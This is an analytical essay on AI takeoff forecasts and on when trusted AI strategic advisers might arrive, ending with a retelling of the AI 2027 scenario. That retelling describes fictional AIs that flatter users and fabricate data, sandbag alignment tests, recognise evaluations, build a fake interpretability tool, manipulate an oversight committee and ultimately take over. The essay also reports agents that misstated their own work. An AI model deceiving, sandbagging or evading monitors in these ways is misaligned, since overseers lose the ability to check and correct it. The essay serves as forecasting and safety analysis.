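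1. Thirty times the speed at 22% efficiency gives about 7x.
2. Having 30 times as many researchers adds a factor of 3.
3. Making everyone as good as the best researcher adds a factor of 2.5.
4. The lack of variety among copies costs roughly half, which leaves about 26x.

The other method starts from interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They estimated how much faster AI would progress if a company had 30 copies of each employee, all working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 1.5x to 20x, with an average of about 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average because only about half of AI progress comes from software, then multiplied by 2.5 for the quality of the researchers, which gives roughly 25x.

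The two methods agree surprisingly well, but both use the same factor of 2.5. It is based on guesses by eight of the forecasters' friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median guess was that a company staffed entirely with its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed with its median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland counted half the doublings in that gain, which gives 2.5.

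### The later model follows research taste

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the four cases with a single quantity, research taste. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, better taste means learning more from each experiment. The model's time from Automated Coder (AC) to SAR depends mainly on how much the AC speeds up research, how good AI's taste is when the AC arrives, and how quickly taste improves as effective compute grows.

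The forecasters compare an AI's taste with that of human researchers. Lifland's median estimate is now that a top researcher at an AI company gets about four times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. An AI with median taste would need about four experiments to learn what the top researcher learns from one. As the AI's taste improves, each experiment produces more progress, so effective compute grows faster, which in turn makes taste improve faster. In the model, AI reaches SAR when it matches the top researcher.

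The old 15% case is now the possibility that an AC already has excellent taste. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected the typical SC to have the taste of a researcher at the 25th percentile of the company's staff. The two cases about training environments are now part of the rate at which taste improves. The scientific obstacle, which had a 30% probability, has no obvious counterpart. The forecasters estimated the rate of improvement in taste from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures, and that history can't show an obstacle specific to research.

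With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model put SAR in 2030, a year after AC, and his personal forecast had the same gap. The earlier forecast had put four months between the two milestones, but it defined both of them to be harder to reach. In August 2026 he gave a 50% chance that SAR would arrive before 2029, again about a year after his median for AC.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made changes to the model that have opposite effects on takeoff speed. Early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research led Lifland to raise his median for the rate at which taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. Halstead chose 2.69, while Kokotajlo was already at 3. The group also began to count the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it can benefit from a better algorithm. Earlier versions left this out, which made very fast takeoffs look too likely.

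The full model has 33 parameters, many of them based on judgment, while METR's simpler model has eight. In most simulations of METR's model, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Its author suspects that extremely powerful AI will arrive even if AI never fully automates coding or acquires superhuman research taste. If that is right, the two milestones would still affect how fast AI improves.

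### Experiments need computing power

Many critics think the supply of chips for experiments limits progress far more than the number or quality of researchers does. Some appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step in a process takes 10% of the time and nobody can speed it up, the whole process can't go more than ten times faster.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the rule assumes researchers keep doing the same tasks. An AI that picked experiments three times as valuable would triple the rate of progress even if each one took as long to code and run as before. They also point to the very high salaries AI companies pay their top researchers, which would make little sense if only chips mattered.

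This is a good defence of the 25x for an SAR but a much weaker one of the 5x for an SC, because an SC may have only ordinary taste. Suppose a shortage of chips held the SC to 2x while the SAR still reached 25x. The four human-only years would then take about nine months instead of five. If the SAR reached only 5x, they would take about 16 months. The objection could therefore roughly triple the gap, though 16 months is still fast for four years of research.

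The AI Futures Project accepted part of the objection when it added computing power for experiments to its model. In the updated model, further gains in coding matter less and less as chips run short. Lifland still expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts, partly because a company with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer chips.

AI's own contribution is hard to measure for the same reason. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration. That would leave less of the acceleration to credit to AI systems doing research.

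### Research is hard to grade

Research is harder to grade than code, so a company can't easily train AI to have good research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that this could be a huge obstacle to building the right training environments. But they argue that some research tasks have checkable answers, such as predicting an experiment's result. They also argue that a superhuman coder must already have learned skills that are hard to score, such as writing clean code that does what a scientist intended.

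In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tested AI agents on software engineering and AI research. On two large software projects, each of which might take a person 3 to 30 years, the agents did the equivalent of 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task, they made the equivalent of a few days' to just over a week's progress. The research task involved improving something already well optimised, so the results aren't directly comparable. But its results were easy to check, so a lack of feedback can't explain the difference. The agents were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments.

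Greenblatt thinks taste is improving much more slowly than AI's general ability to work as an agent. He suspects that outside the areas where companies train AI intensively, taste depends mostly on pretraining, the first stage of training on huge amounts of text, which advances perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole. He also thinks AI does far better on tasks it can check for itself than on tasks only its trainers can check, where it does not do much better than on work that is hard for anyone to check. If he is right, asking an AI to predict last year's breakthroughs may help less than Kokotajlo and Lifland hope, because only the trainers know the answers.

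One commenter on Redwood Research's post suggested another reason for the software results. Large projects with ready-made tests break up into small fixes, which a big team could make without understanding the whole project. If so, success on these projects would be weak evidence about research that depends on a good overall idea, which is harder to break up.

AI research taste may nevertheless have improved faster than Greenblatt expected. He wrote in the spring that AI with the research taste of top human experts seemed at least several years away. By August, P-Zero's preliminary results put Claude Opus 5 level with "expert humans" on research-taste tasks whose answers can be checked. Those experts may not be the best in their field, and the test is designed to exclude the judgments that are hardest to check. But several years now looks like too long an estimate for the judgments that can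 be checked.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, draws a bolder conclusion from AI's progress in fields with checkable answers. He thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away and possibly only a couple of months. The strength of the comparison with mathematics depends on how hard results are to check. A computer can verify a formal proof with little computation, but finding out whether a new training method works at full scale can take an expensive training run.

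AI could also speed up research a great deal without excellent taste. Greenblatt thinks much current progress comes from fairly unexciting work, so AIs resembling very fast engineers with mediocre judgment would help a lot. This describes the period between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, when the multiplier is already high but people still have to supply ideas and set the direction.

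### Later improvements are harder to find

The estimate of four human-only years is meant to account for diminishing returns, but only through the forecasters' intuition. They make their assumptions explicit in r, the number of times the value of AI's research labour doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

The estimate assumes that about 10 years of research at the 2025 pace would produce an AI equal to the company's median researcher, and that people would need 5 more years to reach a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Going from 10 years to 15 is about 0.6 doublings of effort. That extra effort yields about five times as much progress, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives an r of about 4.

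Disagreement about r makes more difference to the gap than any other disagreement. Tom Davidson's best guess for r was 2 in 2022 and had fallen to 1.2 by 2025. With r at 1.2 in the same calculation, a fivefold gain takes 1.9 doublings of effort, so the total has to grow from 10 years to 38, and people would need 28 more years instead of 5. Even at an average multiplier of 10, that is almost three years of calendar time.

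Kokotajlo and Lifland think Davidson's number is too low because he mainly measures how much less computing power newer algorithms need to match old results. Better algorithms can also do things that older ones could not do with any amount of computing power. They point out that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for such gains, but they think this correction is too small. Their objection is reasonable, but their own value of r is not independent evidence for it, because they derived that value from their guess about the human-only time.

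The later model separately estimates how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is less favourable to a fast takeoff than the April 2025 forecast, both in this stage and in the stages after SAR.

A single multiplier may also be misleading, since AI could speed up easy discoveries without bringing hard ones much closer. Another commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested that if people alone would reach an advance in 2029, AI might bring it forward to 2028, but if they would need until 2035, AI might save less than a year. This matters most for the scientific obstacle, where fast coding seems least likely to help. Kokotajlo and Lifland nevertheless apply the same multiplier to it as to building training environments.

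### Greenblatt's gaps and the November forecasts

In his spring 2026 forecasts, Greenblatt used a milestone called AI R&D parity, which a company reaches when losing every human who works on AI research would hurt it less than going back to the AI of 2020. People may still contribute a lot at that point, so parity is easier to reach than SAR. His median forecast for parity was early 2031. Ajeya Cotra, who devised the milestone, gave early 2030 for a comparable one.

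Greenblatt put the chance of parity by the end of 2028 at 30% and the chance of full automation by then at 26%. Full automation here means that losing all the humans would slow research by only about 5%. The similar figures suggest that he expects full automation soon after parity. A reader noticed that in every year of his chart, AC was more likely to have arrived than parity, which fits the usual expectation that coding will be automated before research.

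His medians for parity and for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) were about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035. The two numbers differ because the wait for parity and the wait from parity to TED-AI could both be very long. Suppose the first milestone takes 1, 2 or 6 years with equal probability, and the second independently takes another 1, 2 or 6 years, also with equal probability. The median time between them is 2 years. But the median of the nine possible totals is 7 years, so the medians for the two milestones are 5 years apart. For the same reason, the one-year difference between Kokotajlo's medians for AC and SAR probably overstates the gap he expects.

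In November 2026, after METR reported on how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues forecast when SAR would arrive without first forecasting a coding milestone. Their simplest method extrapolates the recent improvement in research taste linearly and reaches SAR in July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty. They also ran the full model and kept only the runs that matched METR's findings. In the median run, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026, and the median date for SAR was February 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

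If those runs are right, taste has been improving alongside coding, and AI may already be much of the way to SAR by the time it can do all the coding. The gap would then be short for a different reason than in the original forecast, where SCs started with below-average taste but did the remaining research quickly.

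## Why general and strategic ability are placed after AI research

The April 2025 takeoff forecast places two milestones after the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), first the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and then artificial superintelligence (ASI). ASI is the forecast's first milestone that requires AI to be good at anything besides AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland date SIAR and ASI by the method they used for SAR.

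| Step | Human-only years (80% range) | Multiplier at start and end | Simulated calendar years (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3–380) | 25 and 250 | 0.3 (0.04–56) |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 (2.4–1,000,000) | 250 and 2,000 | 0.16 (0.01 to over 100) |

### How 95 years become two months

At a constant 250x, 95 years of human research would take 0.38 years, or about four and a half months. At a constant 2,000x it would take 17 days. The multiplier climbs from 250 to 2,000 during the step, so the formula for the earlier climb from 5x to 25x applies here too:

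95 × (1/250 − 1/2,000) / ln 8 ≈ 0.16 years

That is about two months. The same formula turns the 19 years from SAR to SIAR into three and a half months.

The 95 years come from a chain of guesses by Kokotajlo and Lifland. They first guess that it takes 10 years of research to reach an AI as good as the median researcher and 5 more to reach SAR, so total effort grows 1.5-fold, from 10 years to 15. The step to SIAR is by definition twice as large, so total effort has to grow by 1.5², or 2.25-fold, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19 years. If they had guessed 10 years instead of 5 for the step to SAR, the same rule would have given 60 years instead of 19.

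The forecast measures the final step in multiples of the jump from SAR to SIAR. Gaining the required lead over a whole profession, rather than over one company's staff, takes a bit less than one jump. Extending that lead from AI research to every other cognitive task takes about half a jump. The forecast puts the total at 1.25 jumps, then raises it to 1.5. With median values throughout, this rule gives about 80 years. The simulation, which draws from wide ranges, has a median of 95 years.

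That half a jump is all the forecast allows for learning law, medicine, diplomacy and everything else outside AI research. It multiplies total effort by 1.5. If an SIAR did this part first, it would take about 17 human-only years, or 25 days at 250x.

The multipliers come from the survey of eight friends at AI companies. The median answer was that research taste alone makes a company of top researchers 3.25 times as fast as a company of median ones. Two gains of that size multiply to roughly 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. For ASI, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply by another 8.

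This assumes that better research taste continues to help far above the human range. The argument for this is that skill among human researchers shows no sign of levelling off at the top, and that a thousand Earths would probably contain someone about ten times better than today's best. This is a reasonable argument that such ability is possible, but it provides little evidence about how quickly anyone could build it.

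Three forecasters from FutureSearch estimated that the step from SAR to SIAR would take 11.5 years with humans alone, less than Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated. With AI's help, they expected it to take a full calendar year, more than three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland did. These estimates imply that AI would speed up the research by about 12x on average, less than the 25x that Kokotajlo and Lifland assume at the start of the step. The FutureSearch group apparently thought the remaining research was easier, but that AI would speed it up far less.

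Kokotajlo and Lifland think the million-year end of their range is probably too high. They also don't know how to handle the possibility that AI may eventually make discoveries that people never could, which would make the multiplier infinite.

### Strategy has no date of its own

The December 2025 model keeps SIAR and ASI and adds Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which it places a certain number of median-to-top-researcher jumps above SAR. In the model, an AI therefore reaches the level of a top lawyer or diplomat once it is good enough at AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes this conversion from AI research ability to general ability as "very rough". According to a reader who went through the model with its makers, the number of jumps is one of the settings that could stretch the time from Automated Coder (AC) to ASI past six and a half years.

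Takeoff after SAR is slower in this model than in the April 2025 version, where each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. With Lifland's median values in the new model, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before if better research taste is the only thing driving progress. Going from 25x to 2,000x takes a little over six doublings. Six doublings take about three times as long as the first one at a ratio of 0.7, and about ten times as long at 1.2. More computing power and better coding make up some of the difference, and in 38% of the simulations the doublings still get faster.

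Lifland gave a 30% chance that ASI would follow AC within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. The same reader reported median times from AC to ASI of about two years for Lifland and a year and a half for Kokotajlo, whose median dates for AC and SAR were one year apart. Subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests perhaps half a year or somewhat more between SAR and ASI, with TED-AI in between.

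The November 2026 forecasts also imply a short gap between SAR and TED-AI. All the forecasters think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If TED-AI can't come before SAR, even the most cautious of their forecasts implies at least a 35% chance that TED-AI arrives by the end of 2027, given that SAR does. Greenblatt's median gap of 1.75 years is much longer, but he counts from AI R&D parity rather than SAR.

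None of these figures is a date for strategic ability. The April 2025 definition of ASI covered "every cognitive task", so AI in that forecast would become a superb strategist by the median date of April 2028 at the latest. The newer dates don't set even that limit, because the later definitions cover "virtually" all tasks and an AI could qualify as TED-AI while still weak at strategy.

What puts trusted strategic advisers late is a set of assumptions, most of which concern general ability and apply to strategy only by extension.

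### Companies train for AI research first

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect companies to automate AI research early because the incentives are strong, the data is easy to get, and the work is mostly cognitive. They add that coding has so far been one of the jobs most exposed to automation. Consistent with this, Owen and Bye (2026) note in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that leading AI companies say they are building automated AI researchers.

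Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for the opposite order in an essay for Epoch AI. They think AI research requires such a broad set of abilities that AI might automate it after most ordinary work. They also expect most of AI's economic value to come from doing ordinary jobs, since economists usually credit research and development with only about 20% of growth in labour productivity. A company pursuing that value would then train its AI for accountancy and sales as hard as for research.

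Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that AI research requires broad abilities, but expect companies to automate it early anyway. If they are wrong, general ability would arrive before SAR or along with it. Strategic ability would also arrive earlier, but only if AIs learn it from ordinary office work, which is doubtful for decisions such as whether to sign a treaty. Their view is fairly easy to test, because if it is right, AI will match top experts in AI research before it matches those in most other professions.

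### AI learns checkable work faster

One argument for expecting AI to master coding before research taste is that code is easier to check. The same argument implies that strategy will come later still. A company can test code in seconds and a new training method in days or weeks, but a government may wait years to find out whether an export ban worked, and it never sees what would have happened without the ban.

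Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think the gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones is growing. They cite a test by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credits for running the AI, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a top conference.

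The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They understood the questions and proposed directions much like those of the human authors. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their AI credits unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

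This is good evidence about judgment, but it comes from only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Most of the runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan all co-wrote the study, so it isn't independent support for their view. One round of tests also can't show that a gap is growing.

Other evaluations have had similar results. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to scientific papers in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas from their own work and listed the conditions an acceptable paper must meet. None of the agents' 135 papers met all the conditions.

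The result of Owen and Bye's test is harder to explain by a lack of feedback. They asked AI agents to find a training technique as good as one that people had recently invented and the agents had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement. The agents could run experiments and measure performance gains, so finding a good idea seems to be difficult even when it is easy to test.

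This evidence also makes the order of the milestones less certain. The agents failed at research, so if AI is held back by judgment that is hard to check, this delays SAR as well as strategic ability. A method that solved the problem in research might then work for strategy too, and the two could arrive close together. Strategic ability would come clearly later only if strategy were much harder to check than research.

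ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, estimated how much this could matter by splitting research taste into two parts. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold up at full scale, which a company can check. The other is judging whether a better score means anything in the real world, which is much harder to check and easier for an AI to game. If both parts improve as quickly as taste does in the AI Futures Project's model, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of that speed, TED-AI arrives in February 2029.

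The delay is only 20 months because progress elsewhere keeps accelerating. The slower rate is assumed rather than measured, but the exercise suggests that poor feedback would add many years only if it slowed AI down a great deal. If AI learned uncheckable work as quickly as checkable work, this reason for putting strategy last would no longer apply, and strategic ability could arrive before SAR.

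### A strong AI researcher can teach itself other fields

The half-jump depends on this assumption. Kokotajlo and Lifland think many of the skills of an extremely good AI researcher would transfer to other fields, especially if the company had trained it in environments designed to teach general skills. Mowshowitz instead emphasises that a company with an SAR can use it to build better AI, so TED-AI follows quickly even if the SAR knows little outside its field.

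The best objection is that some of what AI needs to learn doesn't exist inside an AI company. Tadepalli points out that people who expect slow progress often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think reaching TED-AI requires collecting data from other domains. The writer Tom Reed, whom ronbodkin quotes, thinks the data for most fields other than coding will only become available once companies deploy AI throughout the economy. Strategy looks like an extreme case, because governments make few major decisions and keep much of the relevant information secret.

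Tadepalli finds this kind of obstacle plausible but isn't sure of it. He is more confident that the recent acceleration at Anthropic has no bearing on the question, because METR measured progress in AI research and not how well that progress carries over to anything else. This seriously weakens the case for treating METR's findings as strong evidence for TED-AI in 2027. Lifland and colleagues assume the link between SAR and TED-AI, and faster research at Anthropic doesn't test that assumption.

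Kokotajlo considers learning from little data and continual learning on the job the two most plausible limitations of current AI. He expects advances in both soon after automation greatly speeds up research. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person might learn a lot about strategy from history books, archives and a few years of experience, as human strategists do. But the step to general ability would then depend on a scientific advance, which the half-jump does not separately account for.

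If the assumption is wrong, SAR still comes first, but the gap after it gets longer, perhaps by years. AI would master different fields at different times, depending on how quickly it could gather experience in each. The best test would be which fields it had learned by then. The half-jump would look about right if each improvement in AI research ability brought similar gains in fields the company had not trained for.

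### Honest advice is hard to train for

The takeoff models date ability alone, yet honesty is probably the strongest reason for putting trusted advisers last.

As with unchecked research, training rewards the answers that evaluators approve of, and on a contested question they may be unable to tell a correct answer from a persuasive one. In Welleck's test, 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents had never done or reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. The evaluators could check those papers against a record, but someone who asks whether a rival state is bluffing has no comparable record to check the answer against.

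Training an AI on cases with a good record might still teach it honesty that carries over to cases without one, much as a superhuman coder would have to learn some skills that nobody can score. But the AI could also learn to be honest only when it expects someone to check. A developer could look for this by asking questions whose answers it has hidden, then comparing how honest the AI is when it expects a check and when it doesn't.

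If honest advice turns out to be easy to train for, trusted advisers could come before SAR, since they needn't be good at AI research. If training for honesty is even harder than expected, strategic ability could arrive on schedule while trust takes much longer or never comes.

An SAR wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align one, meaning to give it the goals they intend. An SAR with the wrong goals might teach itself strategy very quickly, but it couldn't be trusted to train an honest adviser.

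### Waiting that faster research cannot shorten

Much of the disagreement about the later milestones comes down to a simple formula:

calendar time = research work / multiplier + waiting

Research work is measured by how long it would take people without AI, and waiting is time that faster thinking cannot shorten. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a better AI researcher and a proven strategic adviser each take 10 years of research work. The AI researcher also needs a one-month training run, while the adviser needs two years for people to see how its advice turns out.

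| Progress multiplier | Better AI researcher | Proven strategic adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.8 months | 28.8 months |
| 250 | 1.5 months | 24.5 months |
| 2,000 | 1.1 months | 24.1 months |

Raising the multiplier from 25 to 250 cuts the time until the researcher arrives by about three-quarters, but the time until the adviser arrives by just 15%. Under these assumptions, the two projects are equally difficult, and the adviser comes later only because people need time to judge its advice.

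Waiting slows AI research too, which is why the model in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* counts training time.

Some of the waiting can happen during the research. A government that started recording AI advice and its results today would have a track record when a better system arrived, although evidence about one model is only a limited guide to its successor. Testing an AI on past decisions would also save time, provided it had no information about how they turned out.

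### The pace of institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think waiting of this kind will determine how quickly AI changes society. They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the pace of technical progress. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count both as "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects.

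Kapoor and colleagues' 2026 essay argues against two views: that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, and that AI should be fitted into existing professions and rules without changing them. They use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They think the discussion should start there, and that researchers should ask whether computer simulations or different rules could make trials faster, which would shorten the waiting in the formula.

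They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test for it regularly. Their position therefore doesn't rule out an early SAR, but slow institutions could greatly delay a trusted adviser. A ministry might need to settle who may show the adviser secret documents and who is responsible when its advice goes wrong, and a higher progress multiplier wouldn't make officials agree any sooner.

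But slow institutions may not delay informal reliance on AI. A minister can ask an AI for advice without waiting for any reform, and would be more tempted to do so in a sudden crisis. Slow institutions could therefore delay the checks on AI advice more than they delay its use.

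## When AI advice becomes trusted in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, senior American officials begin relying on AI for strategic advice about a year after the first superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and officials begin relying on AI at about the same time in both. The endings differ in whether anyone has good evidence that the AI is honest.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose models range from Agent-0 to Agent-5, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It has two versions with different endings, which are identical up to October 2027.

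### An adviser that agrees with everyone

Agent-3, the superhuman coder of March 2027, is a poor adviser. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which together do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. But Agent-3 has weak research taste, and the safety team soon finds that it is not always honest.

Before honesty training, Agent-3 sometimes makes up data or uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting. Training makes this rarer, but the team can't tell whether the AI has become more honest or better at lying. Agent-3 passes the honesty tests on well-defined machine-learning tasks, where researchers can recognise a dishonest answer and train against it. On philosophical questions it tells users what they want to hear. On politics it agrees with the user if it knows their view, and otherwise repeats the typical view of news outlets and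 educated elites. Kokotajlo and colleagues place these findings in April 2027 but also describe them as the result of months of testing, so the date is approximate.

Agent-3 is least useful on the AI race, where OpenBrain most needs candid advice. When staff ask about it, Agent-3 answers that current methods raise serious theoretical concerns but seem to be working well in practice, which is close to what the staff already think.

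To look for this kind of flattery, the safety team asks Agent-3 to judge the same plan twice, first as OpenBrain's and then as a competitor's, and checks whether the verdict changes. This can expose an adviser that favours its listener's side, but not one that gives the same wrong answer both times.

OpenBrain starts using Agent-3 for strategy anyway. From June 2027, Agent-3 increasingly suggests how to divide up the company's resources and handle its relationship with the government. Managers become less sceptical as it builds a good record on short-term decisions. It is not yet superhuman, and its flattery still limits its value on decisions whose effects are hard to evaluate. OpenBrain therefore relies on its advice to some extent before the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives, based on a record that gives little evidence of how well it advises on the most important decisions.

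The President is more aware of the danger, and by August he wonders whether the AIs might flatter him first and betray him later, as people often have. OpenBrain assures him that its systems have passed extensive tests and are fully obedient, though in April its own safety team could not tell whether Agent-3 had become honest. In August, human officials are still drawing up the government's options, including an arms-control treaty and strikes on Chinese data centres.

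### The October 2027 decision

In September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, and a single copy of it does AI research better than any human. An appendix dates the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to August instead, possibly because OpenBrain's progress multiplier has by then reached 25, the value the takeoff forecast assigns to SAR.

Agent-4 is also misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and the small part meant to teach honesty could work only where answers could be checked. It ends up valuing success at its tasks and faster AI progress, and treats most other things as annoying constraints. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

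By this time Agent-4 largely controls the company's daily operations, including its cybersecurity. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that OpenBrain "has placed substantial trust in an untrustworthy AI". People's treatment of an AI shows whether they trust it, but its trustworthiness depends on how it behaves, including when nobody can check. The three tests for a trusted strategic adviser include actual reliance, which measures trust, and shown honesty, which measures whether people have good grounds for that trust.

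OpenBrain finds warning signs. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been using some of their intelligence to do those tasks badly. Probes that monitor the model's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover more than its work requires. But the probes are prone to false alarms, and Agent-3, which runs the alignment tests, takes little care to give people an accurate picture. The tests are also shorter and simpler than Agent-4's real work, so Agent-4 recognises them and behaves well.

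In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. After a public outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The committee has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4.

The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it seriously risks an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They think a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or quickly negotiated a treaty. The CEO pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise that adds safety training and improves monitoring with almost no loss of speed.

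A trusted strategic adviser would be extremely valuable here, but the committee has no AI it has good reason to trust. Agent-4 is the AI under suspicion, and Agent-3 tells OpenBrain's staff what they want to hear about this subject. Even Agent-2, which is mostly aligned, tends to repeat the company's line on any topic where the company has one. The committee hears its arguments from people, some of whom have a stake in continuing.

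The gap between the milestones is therefore a problem for the committee in this story, because AI research has sped up so much that it must decide quickly, and nobody has yet built an AI that can help it decide well. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, so two members changing sides would turn one ending into the other.

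### The race ending: ability and reliance without honesty

OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little and adjusts its written rules, which removes the warning signs but doesn't fix the problem. Agent-4 continues designing Agent-5. When people ask about the research, it pretends the work is too complicated for them and gives needlessly confusing explanations.

Agent-5 meets the ability test in November 2027, in a chapter called "Superhuman Politicking". It is far better than any human at AI research. It has had no explicit training in most other fields, but it can quickly teach itself to outdo the top experts. With access to OpenBrain's emails and internal messages, it becomes better at company politics than any group of people. This happens eight months after the superhuman coder arrives and three months after the appendix's date for the superhuman AI researcher. The timing assumes that an AI that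 excels at AI research can learn other skills very fast.

Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's website has a side panel of numerical forecasts. Readers have quoted the panel's ratings of Agent-5 in December 2027 as 4.0 for politics and 3.9 for forecasting, both "wildly superhuman".

Agent-5 uses its political skill on the people who decide how far to trust it. It knows what evidence would make the committee stop the project and makes sure none appears. It also produces evidence in its favour, including a fake tool for reading an AI's internal workings. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but wrongly reports that the model's thoughts are harmless.

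The evidence that Agent-5 is honest is weak because Agent-5 controls how people collect it. Agent-5 made the tool that backs up the case for its honesty, and it largely designed the system that monitors it. The committee would probably still say that Agent-5 had passed the honesty test, since the committee has seen a polished case and a working tool.

In AI 2027, the President also gets bad advice from people, without any help from AI. In November, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, partly because Chinese safety researchers have frightened him, and most Americans favour talks. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while America is winning, and he decides not to pause.

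In December 2027, cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress gain direct access to Agent-5, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that Agent-5 will be a trusted adviser to most senior government officials within a few months, which means early 2028. To these officials, losing it would feel like having to work without a laptop and being abandoned by a best friend. Those who refuse to use it lose ground to rivals who do.

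Agent-5 is popular because most of its advice is excellent. It explains complicated issues and finds strategies better than any human adviser could. It is selectively dishonest, for example by playing down arguments for actions that would go against its interests. A few people notice, but their evidence is circumstantial and others dismiss them as conspiracy theorists.

In AI 2027, the authorities almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations by mid-2028. Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and they set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States.

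The deception is still undetected in 2029, when people grow more confident with every week that passes without AI treachery. The AI cares more about succeeding than about acting quickly, so it waits until mid-2030 to kill nearly everyone. A government that recorded an AI's advice and its results could therefore gather evidence of the AI's skill, but a patient, dishonest adviser would build up the same record as an honest one.

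In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of controlling their future. By the time most senior officials trust Agent-5, discovering that it is untrustworthy would hardly help them.

AI 2027's appendix on persuasion argues that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and strategy as a typical corporate lobbyist. By then, the committee had already decided that things were probably fine, nothing had visibly gone wrong since, and China was close behind. If this is right, leaders could come to rely on AI advice well before AI becomes a superhuman strategist.

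### The slowdown ending: honesty before ability

In the other ending, people have good reason to trust an AI adviser only after OpenBrain exposes Agent-4, builds an AI whose reasoning people can read, and finds a training method that gives an AI the intended goals.

OpenBrain begins by cutting off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to write to one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 saved at different times. The copies all claim that the research is too complicated for people to understand, but they can't coordinate their answers to follow-up questions, so they contradict one another. The researchers conclude that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to interpret an AI's inner workings and has been hiding the results. OpenBrain's leaders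 then shut Agent-4 down.

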